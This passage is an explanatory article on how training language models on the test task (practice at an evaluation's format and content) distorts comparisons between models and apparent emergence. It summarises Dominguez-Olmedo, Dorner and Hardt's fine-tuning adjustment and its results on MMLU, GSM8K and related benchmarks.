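# Training on the test task: how task practice distorts comparisons of language models and claims of emergence

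## The paper and the practice it names

Training on the test task means using knowledge about an evaluation when training a language model, without necessarily using any of the evaluation's own questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named the practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They argue that newer language models beat older ones on two well-known tests largely because the newer models had more practice at the kind of task in those tests, and that the lead disappears once every model gets the same practice. They also attribute much of what researchers call emergence, where an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, to training on the test task.

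Hardt directs the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner were doctoral researchers there, Dorner with a second affiliation at ETH Zurich. The three posted the paper in July 2024 and revised it for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, which chose it for an oral presentation (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2025). The conference version compares 56 models (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), up from 53 in an earlier version. Some estimates changed slightly between the two versions, but the thesis stayed the same.

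### What counts as training on the test task

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more specific collection of text. Developers use it to turn a base model into a chat assistant, typically with instruction data, which pairs sample requests with good replies.

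Predicting the next token of a web page is very different from answering exam questions, and developers do a good deal of engineering to get models trained on the first task to perform well on the second. Training on the test task is one way to do this. It differs from data contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

Two models can get misleading scores on the same multiple-choice history exam for different reasons. Developers trained one on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams, so it has become good at matching a list of options to a letter. This is task practice, and the skill carries over to any exam in that format. The other model's training data happened to include the exam itself, with the answers. This is contamination, and the model's score may collapse on new questions about the same history. Both scores are misleading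 when compared with the score of a model that had neither advantage, but only contamination breaks a rule. Keeping an exam secret guards against contamination but not against task practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say explicitly that training on the test task is not malpractice. They add that contamination is usually an accident of collecting text in bulk, whereas task practice is often a deliberate design choice.

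The two practices are harder to tell apart outside such examples. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a popular leaderboard of openly available models, replaced the leaderboard's tests in 2024 and gave contamination as a main reason. Its staff described the problem as models possibly trained "on benchmark data or on data very similar to benchmark data". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that this phrase covers both practices. A practice question that differs from a test question only in its numbers would be hard to classify as either.

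Developers began to mention such methods in their models' technical reports in late 2023, and the paper takes its examples from these reports. The Chinese company Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI openly report adding instruction data to the pretraining of Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7, respectively, a stage that used to consist of ordinary text. Stability AI reports rewriting some of StableLM 2's pretraining datasets to look more like question answering.

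Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 are subtler cases. Their developers chose the mixture of pretraining text partly by comparing the benchmark scores that candidate mixtures produced. If a mixture wins because it happens to contain more quiz sites and worked solutions, the selection adds practice for the test even if nobody inserted an exam question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this implicit training on the test task. They suspect that something similar happened with some datasets reputed to be high quality. The best performer in DataComp-LM, a competition to build better pretraining data, came from a filter that used a popular fine-tuning dataset as its example of good text.

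The definition widened as the paper was revised. The first abstract mentioned only techniques for including task-relevant data in pretraining. The conference abstract covers any practice that uses knowledge about evaluation tasks at training time, which includes fine-tuning and better fits the Gemma and Llama 3 cases. The wider definition is harder to apply, though. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that the amount of task practice in a given model is unobservable, because developers are rarely open about their data and it is unclear how far a particular method counts as practice, so they do not try to measure it model by model.

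### Why the problem arose

For a long time, machine learning had a simple defence against unequal practice. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page for *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes it: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. Each benchmark came with both sets, so competitors could use different methods but all trained on the same examples.

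Through the 2010s, researchers compared pretrained language models by first fine-tuning each one on the benchmark's own training set. The fine-tuned models had no use beyond making this comparison fair.

That habit faded after OpenAI's GPT-3 popularised few-shot prompting in 2020. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question (five is standard for both of the paper's main tests). This takes much less work than fine-tuning, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think is probably why evaluators adopted it. Over the same years, developers stopped using common pretraining data. Each now assembles its own, treats the choice of data as part of the model's design, and often keeps it secret.

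Together, these changes remove the old guarantee. Direct evaluation, which tests a model as released with no further training, now compares models that have had different and unknown amounts of practice. Putting five examples in the prompt does little to even this out when one model may have trained on hundreds of thousands.

One response would be to forbid training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this is hopeless, and illustrate the point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The city lies at 2,340 metres, and runners who had trained at altitude at home arrived better prepared for the thin air. People argued hotly over the results, but the organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than ban it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

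The paper argues that competitors who know the conditions of a contest will prepare for them, and that no one can reliably detect, prohibit or discourage such preparation in language models. Existing methods for identifying a model's training data work only some of the time. A ban may not be desirable either, since a model that handles questions well is more useful than one that does not.

The paper proposes an adjustment in which every model under comparison is fine-tuned on the same, sufficient amount of task data before it is tested. The amount must be sufficient because practice should have diminishing returns, so that a model that has already had a lot gains little from more while an unpractised one catches up. In terms of the Olympic story, the organisers now take every runner up the same mountain before the race instead of leaving athletes to find their own. Whoever runs the comparison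 therefore needs computing power, suitable practice data, and models that an outsider can fine-tune.

### The two tests

The paper's main evidence comes from two benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests world knowledge through multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25 per cent. GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve. It has no answer options, so guessing scores close to zero. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose these two as arguably the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. The announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 3 all included scores on both.

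There are two common ways to put a question with fixed options to a language model, and the choice between them matters a great deal. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis, and the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. In the multiple-choice format, standard for MMLU, the prompt lists the options beside the letters A to D, and the model has to produce the right letter. In cloze evaluation, the prompt leaves out the options. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

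A model could have learned enough about plants and carbon dioxide to pass the cloze version and still fail to connect that knowledge with the letter B. Smaller models are especially prone to favour the letter A whatever the question, a bias that Dominguez-Olmedo documented with other colleagues in 2023. A multiple-choice score therefore reflects both knowledge and skill at the format, and practice can improve the skill without adding knowledge.

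MMLU and GSM8K no longer do much to separate the leading models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks, including these two, and compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of the measurement. On 29 of the 60, the gap was less than about 0.6 of its standard error, so the top five were practically tied. The share of benchmarks with such ties was 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old and 42.9 per cent among those under two, though this trend was not statistically significant. The measure treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes ties easier to find on large tests.

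Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1 per cent even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten answer options instead of four, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index of model ability. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found 42 per cent of GSM8K's questions invalid, so a lead of a point or two near the top of the scale means very little. MMLU and GSM8K still produced a wide spread of scores on the models in the paper, which are older and weaker, dating from 2021 to mid-2024.

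### Compute and emergence

To ask whether newer models are better for their size, one needs a measure of size. Parameter counts alone will not do, because developers can train a small model for much longer than a large one. The paper uses pretraining compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations that went into pretraining. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the estimate is

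C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rule of thumb: for every token, each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out the correction.

Two of Meta's models show why this is useful. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Llama 2 70B, from the year before, has 70 billion parameters but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times the size of Llama 3 8B but used only about 17 per cent more compute in pretraining. It used the most compute of any model in the paper. Pythia 70M, from the research group EleutherAI, used the least, at about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, which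 gives a range of nearly 7,000 to one.

The formula requires D, the number of training tokens, so it cannot be applied to models whose developers never disclosed that number, such as GPT-4. It also ignores the content of the tokens, so a trillion tokens of miscellaneous web pages and a trillion tokens rich in exam questions give the same C. At equal compute, newer models scored higher on average than older ones, by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The cause could be better training methods or simply more relevant practice, and C cannot be used to distinguish the two.

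Compute is also the scale on which researchers look for emergence. Jason Wei and colleagues gave the word its current sense in 2022, when they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of accuracy against compute, the line stays flat at chance and then turns sharply upwards at the point of emergence. For example, if models at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs all score about 25 per cent on a four-option test, no one could extrapolate from those results to predict that a model at 10^23 would score 45 per cent.

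Wei and colleagues reported this pattern for both MMLU and GSM8K. It worried people concerned with AI safety and those planning expensive training runs, because it suggested that a larger model might have abilities, including dangerous ones, that had not shown up in tests on smaller models. Researchers dispute how much of the pattern comes from the models and how much from the choice of metric or, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose, from a lack of practice at the task.

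## Fifty-six released models compared before and after the same fine-tuning

To test whether newer models owe their lead to better methods or to more practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave finished models the same practice and checked whether the newer ones were still ahead. Retraining every model from scratch on one dataset would answer the question, but it would cost far too much, and most developers keep their data private.

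### The models as released

The 56 base models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All are labeled "pretrained" on Hugging Face's leaderboard, none of their technical reports mentions fine-tuning, and all their developers have disclosed the number of training tokens. Thirty-four models date from before November 2023, two from that month, and 20 from after it.

Eight of the older models belong to EleutherAI's Pythia family, and eight of the newer ones to Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2. Models from one family share data and methods, so eight related models provide much weaker evidence than eight unrelated ones. The paper's significance tests allow for this by treating each family as one group.

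To compare the two generations at equal compute, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores on each test:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The point of emergence, c_e, is a value of log C. Below it the max term is zero, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and is unrelated to the parameter count N in the compute formula. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute, and ε is random noise.

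Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 0.25, c_e is 22, α is 0.20 and θ is 0.07, with logarithms to base 10. An older model trained with 10^23 FLOPs should score 0.25 + 0.20 × (23 − 22) = 0.45, and a newer one with the same compute should score 0.52. To reach 0.52, the older model would need another 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35 units of log C, or about 2.2 times the compute. A seven-point lead can therefore make it look as if newer models need about half the compute to reach the same score.

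The equation assumes that the lead is the same size at every scale, which is a simplification. The smallest newer model used about 7 × 10^21 FLOPs and six of the Pythia models used less, so there are no newer models to compare with the older ones at the bottom of the range.

The estimates of θ were 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K. Both are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. Developers usually treat an improvement of a few points as substantial.

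### The adjustment step by step

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first chose practice data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used the auxiliary training set that comes with the benchmark. It pools the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than sampling MMLU questions, and holds about 100,000 examples, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, for about 600,000 examples and 200 million tokens.

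Each model was then fine-tuned on the data for three epochs, with all of its parameters updated. The multiple choice and mathematics data were kept separate, so each base model yielded two fine-tuned versions, one for MMLU and one for GSM8K. Both tests were then run again and the equation was refitted.

Three passes through the mathematics data add 600 million tokens of training, at most 0.2 per cent of the 300 billion or more that each model had already processed in pretraining. Fine-tuning all the models still took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, some 25 times as long as testing them.

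After the adjustment, the lead disappeared. On MMLU, θ fell from 0.073 to −0.005, and on GSM8K from 0.191 to within 0.005 of zero, with neither remaining difference statistically significant. Compute also predicted accuracy better, as the share of variation that the equation accounts for (R²) rose from 94 to 99 per cent on MMLU and from 90 to 96 per cent on GSM8K. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar contrast using a different method. Compute predicted the best performance that models reach after further training more reliably than it predicted the raw accuracy of base models, and a base model trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than one trained with less.

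The convergence came mostly from the older models, many of which scored at chance before the fine-tuning and made double-digit gains after it. The newer models gained comparatively little, as one would expect if they had already had most of the practice that the fine-tuning supplies.

The same pattern could also arise if the fine-tuning suited the older models better. The setting that matters most here is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. At the standard rate, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, OLMo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B, all newer models, so the researchers had to use a rate ten times lower for them.

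Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any later change, so fine-tuning can do more damage. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo 1B did over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion. Newer models tend to be pretrained on far more tokens for their size. Llama 3 8B had almost 1,900 per parameter, compared with about 29 for Llama 2 70B. If the fine-tuning held back newer models' scores while raising those of older models, it could hide a real lead.

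Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested for this kind of bias on MMLU. They tried five learning rates, gave each newer model whichever worked best for it, and left the older models on their original settings. Even with this advantage for the newer models, θ moved only from −0.005 to 0.005, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. They did not report the same check for GSM8K, where the gap is much larger, and a better learning rate may not undo all the harm from overtraining. Still, an effect as large as the one Springer and colleagues measured would account for only a small part of a 19-point change.

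### Families, rankings and progress

The adjustment changes which models look well designed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues picked out three families that probably differ greatly in task practice. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a set of curated text collections that contain little test-like material. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which probably contains more of it. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen 1.5.

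As released, Qwen 1.5 beats the other two families at any given level of compute, and every Pythia model scores at chance. After the same fine-tuning, all three families lie on much the same line. Making Pythia larger had improved it, but the scores before fine-tuning didn't show this. Developers nearly always adapt a base model before using it, so the scores after fine-tuning are arguably more useful to a buyer.

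Fine-tuning also changes how the models rank. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that on GSM8K, models move by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and by as many as 21. On MMLU the average is 4.8 places and the maximum is 16. A completely random reshuffle would move each model by about 19 places on average. Part of the movement is probably noise, because the order of models that all score near chance means little.

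The paper also measures progress over time. It plots a frontier showing the best accuracy any model has achieved with a given amount of compute or less, first for older models alone and then for all models. The area between the two frontiers shows how much the newer models have added. After the adjustment, that area shrinks sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08.

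Developers made meaningful progress between 2023 and 2024 that this measure doesn't capture, because it counts only pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and used about as much pretraining compute, but it takes far less compute to run and fine-tune because it has 8 billion parameters rather than 70 billion.

A θ of zero could conceal some real improvement in method that makes up for an inefficient division of the compute budget. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide that budget between parameters and tokens, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling laws. Many newer models are well off that optimum because they are small and trained for very long, and the laws imply that they should do somewhat worse for their compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it noteworthy that they do not.

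### How much of the lead runs through practice

To say that practice caused the lead, one needs a causal model. The one in the paper has four variables: N, C and A as before, and T for the amount of task practice a model has had. A model's date affects both its compute and its practice. Compute may also affect practice, since a larger dataset is likely to include more quizzes along with more of everything else. All three can affect accuracy. In slightly simplified notation:

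T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

Here f and g are lines in log C whose slopes may change at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, η is a constant, and δ and ε are noise. The direct effect of being newer is ψ, the lead newer models would have if practice were equal. The indirect effect is γ × φ, because newer models have φ more practice and each unit of practice adds γ to accuracy.

Fine-tuning can set T even though nobody can observe it. If fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of practice t, then γt is the same for all of them, and the remaining gap between newer and older models must be ψ. Subtracting each model's score after fine-tuning from its original score cancels g(C) and ψN and leaves γ(T − t) plus noise. The average difference in that quantity between newer and older models at equal compute is the indirect effect, γφ.

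Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older and a newer model with equal compute score 45 and 52 per cent as released, and both score 55 per cent after fine-tuning. The older model gained ten points and the newer one three, so the indirect effect is seven points and the direct effect is zero.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the indirect effect at 0.071 on MMLU and 0.168 on GSM8K, both significant. The direct effects are −0.004 and 0.000, with standard errors of 0.009 and 0.032. The 2024 version of the paper gives the same figures, and they add up to the gaps it reported for 53 models. They therefore probably leave out the three Qwen 2 models that the researchers added later.

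A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. For the gap between newer and older models after the adjustment, this interval is narrow on MMLU, from roughly −2 to +1 points, but wider on GSM8K, from about −6 to +6. The GSM8K data are therefore compatible with newer models being six points better at mathematics, around a third of their original lead, or six points worse. The lack of a significant gap is good evidence that practice explains most of the lead on GSM8K, but it does not prove that the two generations are equal.

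The causal reading also assumes that practice added after pretraining works like practice mixed into it, which the researchers examined separately by fine-tuning older models. The most important assumption is saturation, meaning that the fine-tuning gives every model so much practice that its earlier practice no longer matters. Without saturation, T would still differ between models after the adjustment.

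The 2024 version offered direct evidence that the gains from fine-tuning had saturated. Almost all of the improvement came early, and accuracy changed very little over the last quarter of training steps for MMLU and the last fifth for GSM8K. But the learning rate was falling towards a tenth of its peak by then, which would slow any further improvement. The conference version relies instead on the observation that older models caught up with newer ones. This is a little circular, because the conclusion that older and newer models are equal apart from practice depends on saturation.

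In most cases, though, fine-tuning too little to saturate the benefit of practice would work against the paper's thesis, because the newer models would keep some of their head start and still be ahead after the adjustment. Insufficient practice could produce a false tie only if something else lowered the newer models' scores by a similar amount, such as their inefficient division of compute or damage from fine-tuning. A more serious worry is that heavy fine-tuning might overwrite real differences between models instead of revealing them.

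### Other ways of dividing the models

November 2023 is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with cutoffs two months earlier and two months later. They also compared models trained mainly on English with models trained on English and Chinese, regardless of date. This split partly matches the split by date, but several bilingual families, such as Baichuan and InternLM, are in the older group, and several mainly English ones, such as Gemma and Llama 3, are in the newer group. Finally, they ran the original comparison on 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. The table gives each gap in percentage points. The figures after adjustment show only the size of the gap, not which group was ahead.

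| Comparison | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Cutoff September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Cutoff January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| English and Chinese against mainly English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| 36 chat and instruction-tuned models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The language comparison is the most informative of these because it shows that the adjustment also removes a large gap between groups not defined by date. There was no obvious reason to expect bilingual models to have had more task practice, so without the adjustment one might have credited the Chinese text itself with a nine-point gain on an English-language test.

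The chat models are harder for the thesis to explain, since instruction data usually includes some benchmark-like questions and should already have narrowed the gap between generations. The gap is smaller for these models, but not by much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers in early to mid-2023 tuned chat models to please human judges in conversation and paid little attention to benchmarks. Meta's report on Llama 2, for example, has no benchmark scores for the chat versions. Developers have since begun to tune for benchmarks openly.

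### Five harder benchmarks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran all the base models on five of the six tests that Hugging Face chose for its revised leaderboard in 2024: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (difficult science questions), MuSR and BBH (two tests of reasoning), and MATH Level 5 (the hardest tier of a set of competition problems). They left out the sixth, IFEval, because it tests whether a model follows instructions, which base models have not learned to do. The models that had already practised mathematics took MATH Level 5, and those that had practised multiple choice took the other four, so no new practice data was prepared.

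| Benchmark | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Newer models led on all five benchmarks at first. Their leads were smaller in points than on MMLU and GSM8K, but the scores also covered a narrower range. On GPQA, the best model scored only about ten points above the worst. As a share of each benchmark's range, the lead was between 10 and 15 per cent on all five, compared with 15 per cent on MMLU and 25 per cent on GSM8K.

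The results on GPQA and MuSR best fit the thesis that task practice distorts comparisons, because leaked answers would not explain them. Hugging Face's staff considered both tests free of contamination, since access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was very new. Newer models still scored higher on both, but general multiple-choice practice, with no questions from either test, closed the gap.

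The adjustment removed only a third of the gap on MMLU-Pro and about a fifth on MATH Level 5. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material was not similar enough to the tests. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro's have ten, so the models had learned to answer A to D and had seldom seen E to J. MATH Level 5 is full of equations in LaTeX, a typesetting code that is much rarer in the practice problems.

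They checked the first of these explanations by deleting six wrong answers at random from every MMLU-Pro question. With four options left, newer models led by 4.9 points before the adjustment and by 1.6 after it, which was no longer a significant difference. The adjustment removed two-thirds of the gap when the test format matched the practice, compared with one-third when it did not. This supports the explanation, although the remaining 1.6 points could include a real difference in knowledge.

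They ran no such test for MATH Level 5, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers some indirect support for the idea that the mathematics practice may not have been enough for problems this hard. It found that base models score well below what models with similar compute can reach on that benchmark after further training. On MMLU-Pro, it found base models already close to that limit. Extra practice therefore has less to add there, and it is harder to attribute the whole remaining gap to a lack of practice, unless the base models near the limit had already practised in pretraining.

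## Controlled experiments on task practice, question format and emergence

Nobody outside the companies knows how much practice the released models had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they either controlled the practice or changed the questions so that practice no longer helped.

### Giving older models the practice

If newer models are in effect older models with more practice, giving an older model that practice should make it resemble a newer one. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the models from before November 2023 as a control group and fine-tuned a copy of each one trained with at least 7 × 10^21 FLOPs, the compute of the smallest newer model. They trained each copy for one pass through the same multiple-choice or mathematics data that the adjustment uses.

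At equal compute, the copies beat the untouched models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than the 7.3 and 19.1 points by which newer models had led older ones. This is expected, because every copy was trained on the test task and some of the newer models may not have been.

The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the task data, and the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test, which is not statistically significant. This also gives some support to the saturation assumption, since the copies had more practice in total than the controls but no longer scored significantly higher. But the extra practice used the same data, and newer models may have had a different kind of practice.

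In the 2024 version of the experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the older models at random into two halves and fine-tuned one half, which then led by 9.2 and 19.4 points. This design is weaker than comparing each model with its fine-tuned copy, because a random split can put better models in one half by chance, while a model and its copy differ only in the fine-tuning. The two designs gave similar results.

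So practice can produce a gap of the right size. To investigate whether it produced the real gap, the researchers tested how closely older models resemble newer ones after practice. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into groups, to predict whether a model was older or newer from its compute and its benchmark score. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 64.6 per cent of the time using MMLU scores and 73.9 per cent using GSM8K scores. After the older models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to 52.2 and 52.5 per cent respectively.

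A classifier trained on fewer than 60 models could easily miss a subtle difference, and this one had not done very well on MMLU to begin with. The 21-point drop on GSM8K is more persuasive. But the classifier used only two facts about each model, so the two groups could still differ in ways that don't affect these scores.

### The same questions in two formats

The second experiment used two more benchmarks. ARC Challenge consists of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense by asking which continuation of a described event is most plausible. Like MMLU, both offer four possible answers, but evaluators normally use the cloze format for them.

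Suppose a multiple-choice question is about which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis, and the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. In the cloze format, a model that gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 2 per cent as the next words, and each of the other answers less than 1 per cent, is marked correct.

In the multiple-choice format, the same model, if it has had little practice, might assign a probability of 40 per cent to the letter A and 20 per cent to each of the others, whatever the question. It then gets the plant question wrong, although its knowledge of plants is unchanged.

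Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested every model in both formats. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal compute. The figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, which covers 53 models.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

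Only the two gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The researchers also made the opposite change to MMLU, removing the lists of options and scoring it as a cloze test. The newer models' seven-point lead shrank and was no longer significant.

Newer models led only when they had to pick a letter, which is not the pattern memorised answers would produce. A model that had memorised "carbon dioxide" as the answer to this question should also find those words more probable in the cloze format, so newer models should have led there too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, and not necessarily because they know more. The last column of the table supports this, because practice data from the set they had used for MMLU also closed the gap on HellaSwag, which tests something quite different.

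The experiment can't rule out every kind of contamination. A model could have memorised a test question together with its options and the correct letter, which would help it in the multiple-choice format and hardly at all in the cloze format. But older models caught up after practising on other questions. If memorised letters explained the newer models' lead, it would be a coincidence that this practice closed the gap almost exactly on all three benchmarks.

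The cloze format may also be a poor measure of knowledge for some questions. An exam question that begins "which of the following" makes little sense without the options, and the resulting noise could hide a real difference in knowledge. The experiment also doesn't apply to GSM8K, which has no options to remove. Hugging Face's staff named GSM8K as one of two tests that had appeared in instruction-tuning data, so contamination could still account for part of the lead on that test.

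### Practice mixed into pretraining

In both experiments the practice came after pretraining, whereas the developers of newer models probably mixed much of it into the pretraining text. A direct test would change that text, as researchers at Apple did in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), using a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

The researchers converted each of 10 million sampled web documents and thousands of benchmark questions into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They ranked the documents by similarity to each question and kept each document's best rank. They then used these ranks to train a simple classifier, scored the rest of the web text with it, and kept the top 10 per cent. They took the questions only from the benchmarks' training portions and removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

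They trained over 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs and compared average accuracy on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. To reach the same accuracy, models trained on the selected text needed about half the compute of models trained on DCLM-Baseline, the winning dataset from DataComp-LM, and about a fifth of the compute of models trained on unfiltered text. Leaked answers do not explain this, because leaving in documents that overlapped with the benchmarks made almost no difference, and neither did selecting text by the test questions.

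Selecting training text for a single benchmark had much larger effects. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens of text resembling MMLU questions (about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs), scored 53.0 per cent on MMLU. A model of the same size trained on the same amount of text resembling HellaSwag scored 28.7 per cent, barely above chance. On HellaSwag, the first model scored 50.8 per cent and the second 61.5 per cent.

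In a longer training run, however, the model trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks did worse on 39 other benchmarks than one trained on DCLM-Baseline, averaging 44.2 per cent against 46.3 per cent.

These results bear on the suggestion by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that pretraining datasets with a reputation for quality may simply contain more task data. One of the Apple results fits this suggestion well. When BETR and DCLM-Baseline both selected from the same web text, MMLU was the only one of the ten benchmarks on which BETR failed to beat DCLM-Baseline. In the longer training run, BETR scored 62.6 per cent on MMLU and DCLM-Baseline scored 63.1, against 54.6 for unfiltered text. DCLM-Baseline's filter was meant to find good text in general, but it did as well on MMLU as BETR, which targeted the benchmark directly. We would expect this if the filter had been selecting MMLU-like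 text.

However, the documents that BETR ranked highest resembled the benchmark questions only moderately. The models may have learned about the tests' subjects from these documents but got little practice at answering questions. That still counts as training on the test task under the paper's wide definition, because the Apple researchers used knowledge of the tests to choose the data. But a lead that comes from extra knowledge might well survive the adjustment, and the researchers did not fine-tune their models to find out.

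Two other studies suggest that quality filters do more than find task data. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), filtering with a classifier helps in large part by removing bad text, not by making the data more like the examples of good text. The filtered data sometimes worked better than those examples. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered text eventually beats every filtered version, including DCLM-Baseline, if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. The advantage of filtered text therefore depends on how much compute a developer has. Task data probably explains some of what people call quality, but these results make it unlikely to explain all of it.

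### Emergence moves to smaller models

The two Apple models that scored 53.0 and 28.7 per cent on MMLU were trained with the same compute. On a graph of accuracy against compute, the weaker one would appear not to have reached the point of emergence, even though it lacked only the right training text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied this effect by testing older models repeatedly during fine-tuning, each time estimating the compute at which the ability emerged. On MMLU, this was initially about 10^22 FLOPs, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, it had fallen by a factor of about 17, to about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, close to the compute of Pythia 410M. Results on GSM8K were similar.

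They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Its R² rose from 0.63 before practice to 0.95 after practice on 64,000 examples, so compute then explained nearly all the variation in accuracy. This is largely the same finding in another form, because a straight line fits badly when many models are on a flat stretch at chance accuracy and fits better as that stretch shrinks.

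The 2024 abstract by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues said that instances of emergence "largely vanish" after the adjustment. The conference abstract says that they "disappear gradually" as models train on the test task, although the Max Planck Institute's listing of the paper still has the older wording. Even the newer wording goes a little beyond the data. The two smallest Pythia models used less than 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so both are still below the new point of emergence, and MMLU still meets the definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). A caption summarising the main result on the department's website says more exactly that accuracy "picks up at much smaller model scale".

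The shift is still useful because a researcher can cheaply train a model with 410 million parameters and could then see a trend that would otherwise appear only in models many times larger.

### Is the jump an artefact of the metric?

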